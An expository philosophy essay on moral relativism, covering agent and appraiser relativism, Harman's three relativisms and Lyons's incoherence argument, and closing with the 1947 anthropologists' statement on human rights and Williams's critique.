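# Whether an action can be called moral without saying whose moral standard is meant

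## What it means to ask "moral according to whom?"

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to the moral standard of some person or group. A moral standard is a set of norms or values that sorts actions into right, wrong and permitted. The sophist Protagoras seems to have held some form of relativism in ancient Greece. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) recounts that moral philosophers rarely felt obliged to take a position on it before the twentieth century, when anthropologists' studies of other cultures made it prominent. In conversation, it usually comes up when someone calls an action wrong and someone else replies, "According to whom?"

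Asking "moral according to whom?" implies that the person who called the action moral left something out. Whether they did depends on what kind of question "Is this action moral?" is.

The question of whether 2,377 is prime is complete as it stands. It is prime, and anyone who says otherwise is mistaken, wherever they live. But if a Norwegian says January is a winter month and an Australian says it isn't, both can be right, because a month is a winter month only relative to a hemisphere. The conversation usually makes clear which hemisphere they mean. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues compare these two kinds of question and ask which kind moral questions resemble.

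In *What is Moral Relativism?* (1978), the philosopher Gilbert Harman compares being moral to being tall. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and according to Harman it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall, period. Someone who rejects every comparison class and still asks whether George is tall is not asking a deep question, because once we know his height and everyone else's, there is nothing left to find out.

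The hemisphere and the comparison class are both examples of an index, a term from the philosophy of language for something (a place, a person, a group, a standard) that a claim needs before it can be true or false. Wright (2008), in *Fear of Relativism*, explains the term with the sentence "It is raining". On David Lewis's account, this sentence has a truth value only given a place, although no word in it refers to one.

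A question that leaves out an index its answer depends on, such as a place or time, may be merely abbreviated. In *Three Kinds of Relativism*, Boghossian notes that on the usual view the words "It is raining" no more express a complete thought than "Tom is taller than x" does. People still say complete things with them, because the occasion supplies the place and time. The question is ill-posed only if the setting, the asker's intentions and the meaning of the words all fail to supply the index. When a farmer in Kansas asks "Is it winter?", his location supplies the hemisphere, but the same question would be ill-posed if an astronaut in orbit asked it with no hemisphere in mind.

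This is a problem for anyone who thinks that asking "According to whom?" settles the matter. Besides showing that moral truth depends on a standard, they would have to show that nothing settles which standard, and most relativists think something does. Relativists reject the question of whether an act is right or wrong full stop. Harman writes in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* that an act is never right or wrong "period". Velleman (2015) likewise holds in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that it makes no sense to ask whether a practice is wrong *simpliciter* (without qualification), just as a man who is tall for one people may not be tall for another. Both allow that members of a community who share a morality can ask each other what is wrong and get an answer.

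There is a decent reason to doubt that ordinary moral statements are short for longer ones that name a moral standard. Anyone who can use the phrase "to the left of" knows that it needs a point of view and will supply one if asked, but moral words do not seem to work that way. Boghossian argues in *What is Relativism?* that it is implausible that people who say it was wrong of Paul to steal Mark's car intend this as short for a sentence about what some moral code prohibits. This seems right about what people intend, but their statements might still depend on a moral standard without their knowing it, as statements about motion depended on a frame of reference before people realized it.

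### Whose standard it might be

In *Is Morality Relative?*, Garnett imagines a woman called Beth, who lives where people practise polygamy and sees nothing wrong with it. Suppose Beth marries a man who already has a wife. A Londoner says she acted wrongly, and a year later a student in Lima reads the remark.

Agent relativists judge an act by the standard of the person who does it, or of her group. For them, the remark is false if the standard of Beth's community permits the marriage, whatever the Londoner's own views are. Appraiser relativists hold that a moral judgment is true or false by the standard of whoever makes or assesses it. *Some Varieties of Metaethical Relativism* (Francén Olinder, 2016) surveys this view.

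The phrase "makes or assesses" covers two different views. Contextualists (also known as speaker relativists) hold that the Londoner's standard helps determine what he is claiming, so a neighbour of Beth's who replies "She did nothing wrong" may not be contradicting him. Assessor relativists hold that everyone who uses the sentence makes the same claim, but that the claim is true or false only by the standard of whoever is assessing it, which might be the Londoner's on the day and the student's a year later. The choice between the two views depends largely on how each accounts for disagreement.

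Another possibility is that the word "wrong" already has a standard built into it. *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the idea with a non-moral example, the old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. Fred, the artist, assumes that the monster will find her attractive, as if attractiveness depended on her alone. One diagnosis is that Fred has mistaken a function with two inputs, the admirer and the admired, for a function with one. Yudkowsky thinks it is just as good to say that Fred's word "sexy" names one fixed function, which someone could specify in terms of curves, skin and clothing without mentioning Fred, and that the monster's word names a different function. Fred and the monster can then agree that the woman scores 5 on the first and 0.01 on the second.

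If "wrong" names a particular standard, as "prime" does, then asking "according to whom?" is a bit like asking according to whom 2,377 is prime. An action either meets the standard or does not, whoever is judging it. But people with very different values might then mean something different by "wrong", in which case they would not be disagreeing with us when they applied the word differently.

There may also be no standard to name. Invariantism is the view that neither the content nor the truth value of a moral sentence varies with anyone's standard. Many invariantists are moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Error theorists are invariantists but not realists. They think that people who make moral claims are trying to describe objective moral facts, but that there are no such facts.

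Expressivists have another way to avoid specifying whose standard is meant. They hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude or a plan and does not describe a fact about any standard. On this view, the Londoner is expressing disapproval of Beth's marriage, not reporting that he disapproves of it. His standard explains why he makes the judgment but is not part of what he says. Some critics think expressivism amounts to relativism anyway, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open.

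### Varying duties, disagreement and reports

Much of what passes for relativism is only the observation that what is right depends on circumstances. In England Jack ought to drive on the left, and in France Mary ought to drive on the right. Harman points out that both may be subject to a single principle, that one ought to drive on the side that law and custom designate. Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, makes a similar point about food. A person short of calcium should eat plenty of dairy products and a lactose-intolerant person should avoid them, but each case has a right answer.

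In *Relativism about Morality*, Boghossian shows why dependence on circumstances helps a relativist so little. Whether a driver ought to stop for a stranded motorist depends on whether it is the middle of the night, whether anyone else is around to help, and whether the driver has an emergency of his own. But the full claim is that *everyone* ought to stop in some kinds of circumstances and *everyone* may drive on in others. This is a universal moral claim, so anyone puzzled about how there could be universal moral facts should be no less puzzled about this one.

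The circumstances can even include what people believe about morality. Garnett describes a culture whose members eat their dead parents as a mark of great respect, in the belief that this gives the dead further life. A person can hold that there is one true morality for all human beings and still think that these beliefs make a difference to whether the mourners act wrongly. (Garnett's name for this sensitivity to circumstances is "contextualism", which is unfortunate, since it has nothing to do with the view about speakers described above.)

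Deep moral disagreement between cultures, if it exists, does not show that relativism is true either. Garnett grew up listening to anthropologists' stories and thought relativism was obviously true. He later concluded that he had confused what is true with what anyone can claim to know. People disagree about whether God exists, but either he exists or he does not, and one can think so without claiming to know which. The same could be true of morality. Most defences of relativism start from disagreement, but they also need the premise that reason could not settle every fundamental disagreement, even in principle. That premise is much harder to establish than the fact that some cultures practise polygamy.

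Agent-relative reasons are confused with agent relativism mainly because of their name. A reason is agent-relative when a full statement of it refers back to the person who has it. For example, Ann has a reason to care for her child, and Bob has a reason to care for his. This is not agent relativism, because a single standard for everyone can include the rule that parents should look after their own children, and that rule gives Ann and Bob different duties. Harman's example of a debt works in the same way. The demand that people pay their debts applies to both Jack and Mary, but only Jack has borrowed ten dollars from George, so only Jack ought to pay him back.

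People can also use moral words to report what a standard requires without endorsing it, as in "moral by Spartan standards." In an example from Harman, a speaker tells someone that, as a Christian, he ought to turn the other cheek, but adds that the speaker intends to hit back. Ethnographers routinely write this way.

The reporting use matters because asking "according to whom?" easily turns a judgment into a report. Suppose a mother asks whether it would be wrong to take her daughter out of school, and someone tells her that it would be wrong by one code and right by another. Both statements may be true, but she still doesn't know what to do. Boghossian makes a similar point: a liberal and a member of the Taliban can agree completely about the content of the Taliban's code on girls' education, so their disagreement must be about something else. Velleman, a relativist, concedes that naming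 the community turns its norm into a fact an ethnographer might report. He answers that members of a community don't name it when they make moral judgments. They say "wrong" and the context makes it mean "wrong for us", just as "straight ahead" is useful to a pedestrian who might get nothing from a sentence giving his name, the date and the direction. If that is correct, a relativist has some reason not to ask "according to whom?" while deciding what to do.

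### Harman's three relativisms

Harman's 1978 paper separates three claims that are often called moral relativism. One is about the people who act, one is about what moral judgments mean, and one is about whether conflicting judgments can both be correct. A person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

Normative moral relativism is the claim about people who act, and it is close to agent relativism. Harman defines it with some care, so as to keep out cases like driving on the left. Call two people A and B, and call some moral demand D. The view is true if these three things can hold together:

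- A is subject to D and B is not;
- B is subject to some moral demands (so B is not, say, an infant);
- no further moral demand applies to both A and B and explains, given their different situations, why only A is subject to D.

An existentialist could think that each person is subject only to the principles he or she accepts, without thinking that moral language contains a hidden reference to someone's standard. If two people disagree about whether A acted morally, the existentialist can say that at most one of them is right, because A's own principles determine whether A acted morally.

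One objection to this is that if A is bound by D because A accepts it, then there seems to be a demand on everybody to live by the principles they accept. The existentialist would then be offering a universal morality with one rule, against hypocrisy. Harman replies that the general principle need not be a *moral* one. Given what each of them accepted to begin with, it is rational for A to accept D but not for B, so A is subject to D and B is not. The only demand they share is to be rational. This answers the objection, but only by assuming that moral demands cannot bind a person who could rationally refuse them, which many realists would deny.

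Moral-judgment relativism holds that the meaning of a moral judgment includes an implicit reference to the speaker, or to some other person, group or set of demands. Contextualism is the version most relevant here. Harman takes an example from Richard Brandt's *Hopi Ethics*, which suggests that "It would be wrong to do X" means roughly "If I were normal, impartial and fully informed, I should feel obligated not to do X". The word "I" makes the judgment relative to whoever is speaking. But a person who accepts this analysis may be a relativist only about the meaning of moral words. She may also believe that, as an ideal observer, she would apply the same basic principles to everyone, and that two judgments which really conflict cannot both be right.

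Harman is inclined to accept all three claims, but he offers this one only as an account of how relativists use moral words, or should use them. He does not claim that when ordinary speakers say "wrong," they mean "wrong according to a particular moral standard."

Meta-ethical relativism is the claim that conflicting moral judgments about the same case can both be right, even when the case is not borderline. Harman's example is an emotivist, who holds an early form of expressivism on which moral judgments express favourable or unfavourable feelings. An emotivist may think that two people can have opposite attitudes to an act without either getting a fact wrong or reasoning badly, and may therefore count both judgments as right. He will probably deny that either judgment contains a hidden reference to a standard, and he will no doubt apply his own principles to everyone. But he has difficulty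 explaining what he means by "right", since to call a judgment right is normally to agree with it, and he has called two contradictory judgments right.

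## One action judged by two societies

In a 1976 paper, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence", the philosopher David Lyons asks whether relativists contradict themselves. His main example is an abortion. In the version given in an MIT OpenCourseWare ethics handout, *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"*, Claudia has the abortion, Alice judges that Claudia acted wrongly, and Barbara judges that she did not. Suppose Claudia and Barbara belong to a society whose norms permit abortion, and Alice belongs to one whose norms forbid it.

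Lyons considers the group versions of agent and appraiser relativism. Agent's-group relativists judge an act by the norms of the agent's group. Appraiser's-group relativists hold that a moral judgment is valid when the norms of the judge's own group support it, and not otherwise. Each view tells Alice and Barbara what to conclude about Claudia:

| Judge | Verdict under agent's-group relativism | Verdict under appraiser's-group relativism |
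|---|---|---|
| Barbara, whose society permits abortion | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Alice, whose society forbids abortion | Not wrong | Wrong |

The two views differ only over which norms Alice should use to judge Claudia. An agent relativist thinks Alice should set aside her own society's norms, because Claudia does not belong to that society, while an appraiser relativist thinks Alice should apply them.

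Agent relativism also restricts Barbara's judgments once there is a second abortion to judge. Quintelier, De Smet and Fessler (2013), in *The moral universalism-relativism debate*, adapt Lyons's case so that a pro-choice activist and a pro-life activist each have an abortion. Agent relativists must say that the pro-choice activist did nothing wrong, that the pro-life activist did, and that everyone ought to agree. So under agent relativism, even a judge who thinks that women should be free to choose has to condemn the pro-life activist.

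*A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* suggests that appraiser relativists are puzzled that rational people who listen to each other still disagree about morality, while agent relativists are puzzled by the idea that someone could have an obligation that nothing could move them to fulfil. Solving one puzzle does not help with the other. The paper describes an imaginary world of egoists, utilitarians and Pentecostalists who disagree about whether to defraud a pensioner. Appraiser relativism could be true in that world even though everyone there thinks that the wrongness of fraud does not depend on whether the swindler could be brought to care about the victim.

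### The contradiction

Appraiser's-group relativism seems to lead to a contradiction in four steps:

1. Alice's judgment that Claudia acted wrongly accords with the norms of Alice's society, so it is valid.
2. Barbara's judgment that Claudia did not act wrongly accords with the norms of Barbara's society, so it is valid too.
3. A judgment that Claudia acted wrongly is valid only if Claudia did act wrongly, and a judgment that she did not is valid only if she did not.
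4. So Claudia acted wrongly, and she did not act wrongly.

Step 3 is hard to give up. As Harman says of a similar case, presumably the claim that abortion is wrong is true only if abortion is wrong. Contextualists avoid the conclusion by denying that Alice and Barbara make contradictory claims. Assessor relativists avoid it by denying that both claims are true from any one standpoint.

Agent's-group relativism seems to avoid the charge of incoherence because an act normally has one agent but can have any number of appraisers. Only the norms of Claudia's society bear on what Claudia did. By those norms Alice's judgment is false and Barbara's is true, so the two contradictory judgments are not both true. This is why Lyons thinks the charge applies mainly to the appraiser version.

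Agent relativism has a different problem. The British philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral judgments are universal by definition. He imagined an existentialist who tells someone "You oughtn't to do that" but denies that anyone else in the same circumstances oughtn't to do it. Hare thought this use of "ought" would baffle most of us. Quintelier and colleagues point out that his argument is a problem for agent relativism, whereas the complaint about conflicting judgments is a problem only for appraiser relativism.

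An agent's-group relativist can give Hare a fairly good reply: membership of a society is one of the circumstances, so anyone who belonged to Claudia's society could have done what she did. But this reply makes agent's-group relativism sound like a universal rule that people should follow the norms of their own group.

### When Claudia belongs to two groups

Lyons also noticed that an agent may belong to more than one group. Suppose Claudia is a citizen of a country whose norms permit abortion and a member of a church whose norms forbid it. Judged by the norms of her groups, her abortion was right because her country permits it, and not right because her church forbids it. Barbara can therefore reach both conclusions on her own.

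It is hard to say which of Claudia's groups, if any, takes priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people belong to groups defined by culture, religion, territory, ethnicity and gender, among other things, and that which of them counts is itself a morally significant question. If a relativist puts Claudia's church first because religion matters more than citizenship, her country may well rank them the other way round, and the definition of agent's-group relativism does not determine which ranking to use.

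A relativist could also say that an act is wrong if any of the agent's groups forbids it. This gives a consistent verdict on Claudia, but a conscript whose country requires him to fight and whose church forbids it would act wrongly whatever he did. Some philosophers believe such moral dilemmas exist, so a relativist might accept this result. Without some such rule, though, Claudia's case is worse than a dilemma, because a person can have two duties and be unable to fulfil both, but an act cannot be both permitted and not permitted.

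Harman mentions Antigone, who in Sophocles' play buries her brother against the king's orders. If she accepts two moralities, one person can truly say that she acted wrongly in relation to one of them, and another can truly say that she did not in relation to the other, so their judgments only appear to conflict. Harman can say this because he thinks a moral judgment is itself relative to a morality. The same explanation is not available to someone who thinks Claudia's act is simply right or wrong once we know which group she belongs to.

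Relativists could also appeal to each individual's own standard instead of a group's. Lyons himself soon moves on to versions of this kind, as Sturgeon (1994) notes in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism*. This removes the problem of choosing Claudia's group, although she might still accept two conflicting moralities herself. But many relativists like their view because it makes morality more than personal opinion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this advantage disappears if each person has a separate standard. People also sometimes conclude that their own moral values were mistaken, which is hard to understand if those values had authority only because they accepted them.

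### The ways out that Lyons considers

Under Hare's theory, Alice and Barbara could both be right in the sense that both of their judgments could be justified. He held that a person's moral judgment is justified if it follows from reasonable beliefs about the facts and from general principles that the person accepts and that are not arbitrary. A principle is not arbitrary if the person adopted it after considering its consequences and the way of life it represents.

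Lyons agrees that conflicting moral judgments could both be justified, but he does not think this amounts to relativism. Two people with different evidence can both be justified in what they believe about tomorrow's weather, although at most one of them is correct. Hare replies that moral judgments differ from weather forecasts because we cannot appraise them as objectively correct or incorrect, so justification is the only kind of validity they can have.

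Lyons doubts that the idea of justification makes sense on those terms. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes explain his worry with the example of a forecaster who wrongly predicted rain. We would normally defend her by saying that things looked to her just as they would have if rain had been on the way, which assumes that her forecast could have been true. If Alice's judgment could not be true or false, it is unclear what calling it justified would mean. The comparison with evidence is also strained because, once Alice and Barbara agree on all the non-moral facts about Claudia's abortion, it is hard to see what evidence one of them could have that the other lacks.

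A more thorough relativist could say that the content of a judgment, and not just the making of it, is valid relative to a person's principles. Lyons tests this with a case in which Alice and Barbara both condemn Claudia, but the condemnation follows only from Alice's principles. The same judgment is then both valid and invalid, which is incoherent. A relativist will want to reply that it is valid for Alice and invalid for Barbara, and that nothing is valid without qualification. Philippa Foot's writing on relativism sometimes suggests a similar idea, that a judgment can have "local truth" by the standards of the person making it. Sturgeon thinks that this would let Alice and Barbara really contradict each other without committing the relativist to a contradiction, but that it creates "enormous logical difficulties".

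The remaining option is to reinterpret the judgments. Perhaps Alice means that Claudia's abortion violates the norms of Alice's group, and Barbara means that it does not violate the norms of Barbara's. Both claims can be true. Lyons objects that Alice and Barbara think they disagree, and on this analysis they are mistaken. The analysis also has a problem when they seem to agree, because if both said that Claudia acted wrongly, they would be making claims about different norms.

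*A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* uses an example from Robert Streiffer to illustrate the trouble with agreement. Smith says that stealing money is immoral, and Jones replies, "That's true: stealing money is immoral." Anyone who heard this would think Jones was saying the same thing twice. But if "immoral" refers to the speaker's own standard, Jones first endorses a claim about Smith's standard and then makes a claim about his own.

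David Wong, a relativist, offers an explanation of why speakers might not notice that two societies with conflicting moral judgments can both be right. He says people mostly talk about morality with others who share their values, and wrongly assume that conversations between very different cultures work the same way. Streiffer replies that when we think something is impossible, a single counterexample usually changes our minds. For example, "Dogs dogs fight fight" sounds like nonsense until someone explains that it means that dogs that other dogs fight also fight. But people who have heard about deep moral disagreements between cultures still think that both sides cannot be right. Streiffer also points out that Wong's own examples, such as abortion, are disputed within a single society.

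Lyons considers whether the analysis might be rescued by saying that Alice and Barbara disagree in attitude, because Alice disapproves of the abortion and Barbara does not. He answers that moral attitudes rest on moral beliefs. On this analysis, Alice's disapproval rests on the belief that the abortion violates her group's norms, and Barbara accepts that it does, so it is unclear why their attitudes should conflict.

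This seems too quick, because a couple choosing a restaurant can want incompatible things even if each has beliefs only about their own tastes. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes raise the same doubt using the example of peanut butter, then add a better worry. A person who learns that "peanut butter is disgusting" was only ever about her own palate still dislikes peanut butter, but Alice might stop disapproving of what Claudia did if she came to believe that "Claudia acted wrongly" was only about the norms of Alice's society.

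### A principle that Alice and Claudia share

Lyons also discusses Harman, who thinks that when we judge someone's conduct, we invoke only considerations that could move that person if he were rational. Lyons accepts that a relativism based on this is coherent but sees no need for it, since we may hold back from condemning people simply because we cannot influence them or because it seems unfair to judge them by standards they do not share. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes raise the question of whether this is fair to Harman, who not only describes how people judge but also argues that a moral duty must give a person a reason to act, and that people who reason correctly can have different reasons.

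Harman calls a moral demand "ultimate" for a person if no further moral demand explains, given her situation, why it applies to her. Roughly, he thinks different people can be subject to different ultimate demands. His official definition avoids the word "ultimate" so that it does not exclude relativists who think there is always a further demand to explain the last one. Let D be the demand not to have an abortion. Alice and Claudia fit that definition if Alice is subject to D, Claudia is subject to some moral demands but not to D, and no moral demand on both women explains the difference.

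Someone could easily object here that a shared principle must explain the difference, since "Follow the norms of your own group" would explain it. If both women are subject to that demand, the last condition is not met, and the difference between them is no deeper than that between driving on the left in England and on the right in France.

This is awkward for agent's-group relativism, which looks very much like that demand. Harman discusses Richard Brandt's formula that an act is wrong for a person if the moral principles recognised in her society imply that it is wrong. He doubts that this is a form of relativism, because it seems to put forward a moral principle that could apply to everyone. Sturgeon counts it as one kind of agent relativism. Either way, a person who accepts Brandt's formula has a single standard for the whole human race and needs to give a reason for it. Differences between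 societies' norms are not a reason to think that everyone ought to follow the norms of their own society.

Harman answers that the shared principle may be the demand to be rational rather than a moral demand. His answer relies on two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance of the non-moral facts, a failure to think something through, or a mental defect such as irrationality. (To accept a demand, for Harman, is to intend to act on it.) The second is that two people can be free of all these failings and still accept different demands, with no more basic demand that explains the difference. If both assumptions are true, D can apply to Alice and not to Claudia because it is rational only for Alice to accept it.

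In Harman's relativism, the norms of Claudia's society therefore matter only through their effect on what it is rational for her to accept. If she had grown up to reject those norms and firmly oppose abortion, D could apply to her even if everyone around her thought abortion was fine.

He thinks that a demand not to cause animals needless suffering applies to typical middle-class Americans. But going by Brandt's description of Hopi morality, he thinks a typical Hopi does not accept so strong a demand and is not mistaken. He is also inclined to think that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain, and not because they are ignorant, confused or mentally ill. On his view, the moral demand not to kill does not apply to them.

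Many people would take this as a reason to reject his first assumption. They could do so by following William Frankena, who distinguishes a reason that would motivate someone from a reason for thinking that he ought to do something. A moral demand may give the criminal only the second kind of reason. Harman thinks this distinction is ad hoc. But even if he is right about reasons, his explanation may not avoid morality. The demand to be rational may not be a moral demand, but saying that the demand not to kill does not apply to people who could rationally refuse it seems to be a rather alarming moral claim.

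### Relativism as a rival to utilitarianism

In *How Relativism Got Meta*, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli argues that relativism as a whole is a moral claim and belongs to normative ethics, the study of which acts are right and what makes them right. Philosophers usually classify it as metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Relativists think right and wrong depend on what somebody thinks, whether the agent, the speaker or the appraiser, just as utilitarians think they depend on how much well-being an act produces. Sepielli says his view is not original and remembers first meeting it in a paper by Ronald Dworkin.

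If this is correct, relativists have to defend their theory against utilitarianism and its other rivals on moral grounds, and Sepielli thinks they will lose. Suppose Caligula's guards killed him. Whether they did the right thing seems to depend on the guards, the emperor, what he would have done if he had lived, and whether there was any other option. According to speaker relativism, it ultimately depends on the attitudes of whoever is discussing it, perhaps two thousand years later. Claudia's case is similar. People who argue about abortion mention the woman's interests and the moral status of the fetus. They rarely think that some society's norm against an abortion is what ultimately makes it wrong.

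Sepielli argues that explaining *why* certain things make acts right does not put relativism at a deeper level than ordinary moral theories, because they can have two levels as well. Someone could hold that acts are right when they follow certain rules, and that those rules matter because general obedience to them would maximize well-being. Nobody would call that metaethics. Saying that rightness *reduces* to people's attitudes does not set relativism apart either, because a utilitarian can say that rightness reduces to facts about well-being.

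Sepielli suspects that relativism seems different from utilitarianism partly because people so often express doubts about morality by asking "Who says?" The question assumes that someone has to make moral rules, as a legislature has to pass laws. Relativism, unlike utilitarianism, provides that someone. Sepielli finds it very implausible that the wrongness of cutting off a stranger's head depends on anyone's having forbidden it. He adds that the more plausible forms of relativism do not provide a lawgiver anyway, because they appeal to the attitudes people *would* have if they were fully informed. The fact that a mayor would oppose rent control if he were better informed does not make it illegal.

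Lew Godwin, whom Sepielli quotes at length in *More on Relativism*, replies that relativism and utilitarianism answer different kinds of question. Utilitarianism is a standard that sorts acts into right and wrong, while relativism describes rightness and wrongness as properties that acts have only under some standard. A relativist as such therefore cannot say what makes an act right until someone specifies the standard. *The Way Things Go* similarly defends relativism against the charge that "anything goes", on the grounds that it concerns what happens when we call something right or wrong and does not itself tell us what is acceptable.

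Godwin also thinks that nobody could sensibly turn utilitarianism into a theory of what "right" means, because people who refuse to divert the runaway trolley in the thought experiment, and so let more people die, are not confused about the word. Sepielli answers that a word can refer to something without its users knowing it, as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone had heard of hydrogen. If the objection is about what speakers have in mind, he thinks it applies to relativism too, since a reformer who says "My society permits this, but it is wrong" is not confused about the word either.

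Godwin's reply helps contextualist relativists but not agent's-group relativists, whose theory implies that Claudia did nothing wrong and explains why. A contextualist can say that Alice's word "wrong" gets its meaning from the norms Alice actually has, and that those norms forbid abortion because it ends a life, whatever anyone thinks about it. Alice can then say that abortion would still have been wrong if her society had approved of it. Sepielli thinks that refinements like this leave the central problems untouched, presumably because the full explanation still ends with somebody's attitudes. But those attitudes explain why Alice's word "wrong" applies to the acts it does, and she need not mention her society's attitudes when she explains what was wrong with the abortion.

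## The anthropologists' 1947 statement on human rights

Alice has so far only judged Claudia. Her society might go further and try to stop Claudia's society from permitting abortion, and many people think relativism shows that it shouldn't. In 1947 American anthropologists made this kind of argument to the United Nations Commission on Human Rights, which was preparing what became the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

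The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) appeared under the name of the association's Executive Board, but board member Melville Herskovits wrote it. In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale describes finding a letter in which Herskovits told the association's president that he had taken a draft he had sent to UNESCO and revised it for the association to forward to the Commission. Englund notes in *Human rights* (2016) that the association's members never voted on the statement.

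Herskovits asked the drafters how a declaration could apply to all human beings and not just express the values of Western Europe and America. He offered them three propositions:

1. Individuals realize their personalities through their culture, so respecting individual differences means respecting cultural differences too.
2. Nobody has discovered a technique for evaluating cultures qualitatively, and this scientific fact validates respect for the differences between them.
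3. Standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so the more a declaration grows out of one culture's moral code, the less it applies to mankind as a whole.

Much of the text is about colonialism. Herskovits thought most peoples are willing to live and let live. But in Western Europe and America, economic expansion, control of armaments and an evangelical religious tradition had turned the recognition of cultural differences into "a summons to action". Colonizers had used the doctrine of the white man's burden to exploit millions of people and deny them control of their own affairs.

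He therefore wanted the declaration to include a right to live by one's own traditions before defining what groups owe each other. He thought worldwide standards of justice should start from the idea that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". He qualified this by saying that where a government excludes its citizens from power or tries to conquer weaker peoples, someone might appeal to the "underlying cultural values" of its people, who would then realize what their government was doing and restrain it.

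### Steward's reply and the association's later position

Julian Steward, an anthropologist at Columbia University, had little objection if Herskovits only meant that powerful nations should treat colonized peoples with understanding. But a universal principle must also cover the values of the powerful nations. Steward doubted that his colleagues meant to approve of caste in India or of what he called the racial caste system of the United States. Economic imperialism also rests on cultural values, and he asked whether anthropologists were prepared to oppose those values in their own society.

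Nazi Germany was the obvious test of the statement, since young Germans had realized their personalities through the Youth movement. Steward suspected that Herskovits had added the qualification about underlying values as a loophole to exclude Germany, and called the qualification "the fatal breach in the dyke". He argued that anthropologists who oppose some cultural values have to say where they draw the line. He also wondered how anyone could change the disapproved parts of a culture, when anthropologists themselves stressed how closely the parts are connected.

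The loophole is more defensible than Steward allows, because a relativist can consistently tell a people that their government is violating their own standards. But this criticism is available only if those standards do condemn what the government is doing, and they may not.

Steward also argued that the Statement is a value judgment however one reads it. Either it recommends tolerance of all cultural values, even repugnant ones, or it implies disapproval of some, although Herskovits had denied that such judgments have any scientific basis. Steward and other critics, including Homer Barnett, concluded that anthropologists should stick to science and debate values only as individuals.

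According to Englund, anthropologists then largely neglected human rights until the 1980s. In 1999 the members of the American Anthropological Association adopted a very different document, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*. It starts from the Universal Declaration and commits the association to protest whenever a culture denies its own members, or anyone else, the chance to realize their "capacity for culture". It says people and groups have a right to shape their own lives, so long as they do not diminish the same capacity in others. Herskovits had put no such limit on the right to live by one's traditions.

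The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) goes further and describes human rights as inherent in human existence, which means that laws acknowledge them but do not create them. It adds that no jurisdiction should impose on another its interpretation of how to protect these rights. This leaves Steward's question about where to draw the line partly open, because a government can interpret a right so narrowly that little of it remains.

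### Whose "ought" it is

People usually take from the 1947 Statement the argument that because standards are relative to cultures, everyone ought to respect every culture. By that premise, the "ought" in the conclusion also depends on some culture's standard, and it is fair to ask which culture's.

If everyone ought to respect every culture, whatever their own culture's standards, then at least one moral claim is true independently of culture, which contradicts the relativist's premise that none is. A relativist could make tolerance the only exception, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would have to show that the exception is not ad hoc. It is hard to think of an argument for universal tolerance that would not also support some other universal claim, such as one against torture.

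If the "ought" is instead relative to a culture's standards, the conclusion is true only by the standards of cultures that value tolerance, and relativism does not imply that any such cultures exist. This is especially awkward for Herskovits because, by his own account, most peoples already live and let live, while the traditions of Europe and America call for action. The "ought" would then bind the peoples who hardly need it and might not bind the colonial powers he wanted to restrain.

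Choosing between agent and appraiser relativism does not help. Under agent relativism, people are judged by their own society's standards, so conquerors from a society that glorifies conquest do nothing wrong. Under appraiser relativism, everyone judges by the standards of their own society, so opponents of empire can condemn the conquerors, but missionaries can equally condemn polygamy.

Herskovits can avoid this problem by arguing from values the drafters already held. He begins his first proposition with respect for the individual, which they accepted, and tries to show that it commits them to respecting cultures. *Anthropologists and moral relativism*, a class handout, distinguishes this kind of argument from the relativist one and from a political argument that Europeans have behaved so badly that we should put up as many barriers against them as possible. Neither Herskovits's argument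 from shared values nor the political one needs relativism. But respect for individuals is a poor defence of a culture that oppresses them, which is why Steward's examples are so troublesome.

Englund thinks calling Herskovits a relativist is too easy, since Herskovits complained that colonizers had overlooked "the hard core of similarities between cultures". This complaint is a good reason to read the Statement as more than a relativist tract, but it is hard to reconcile with the third proposition.

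The second proposition fails for a simpler reason, because if nobody can evaluate cultures, then nobody has shown that all of them deserve respect. The inability to evaluate cultures does take away one excuse for colonialism, since it means that European culture hasn't been shown to be superior.

### Williams and human sacrifice

In *Interlude*, a 1972 book chapter, the British philosopher Bernard Williams called relativism "the anthropologist's heresy". He attacked what he called its vulgar form, which combines three claims: that "right" can only mean "right for a given society"; that what is right for a society is to be understood in terms of what is functionally valuable for it; and that it is therefore wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. The word "wrong" in the third claim is not relative to any society, so the first claim rules it out.

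Williams uses human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa to show how people slip from one sense to the other. They begin by saying that the practice was "right for" the Ashanti, take this to mean that it was right among the Ashanti, and then conclude that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right, so outsiders had no business interfering. The theory permits them to say only that leaving the Ashanti alone was functionally valuable for the outsiders' own society. They meant more than this limited claim, which Williams doubts was true.

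Williams also thinks it is unclear what a society needs in order to survive. If its values partly define it, then by definition it cannot survive without them, but if it is just a set of people and their descendants, it can survive the loss of a great many values. He complains that some Welsh nationalists suggest that forgetting Welsh would literally kill people. Social scientists may discover something more interesting, such as that people who lose a certain institution will live on hopeless and uprooted. This would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to interfere, but it would not be enough to settle what they should do.

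Herskovits did not define "right" as "functionally valuable", so this part of the criticism does not apply to him. The rest does, because the problem with the final "wrong" arises whatever one thinks makes something right for a society.

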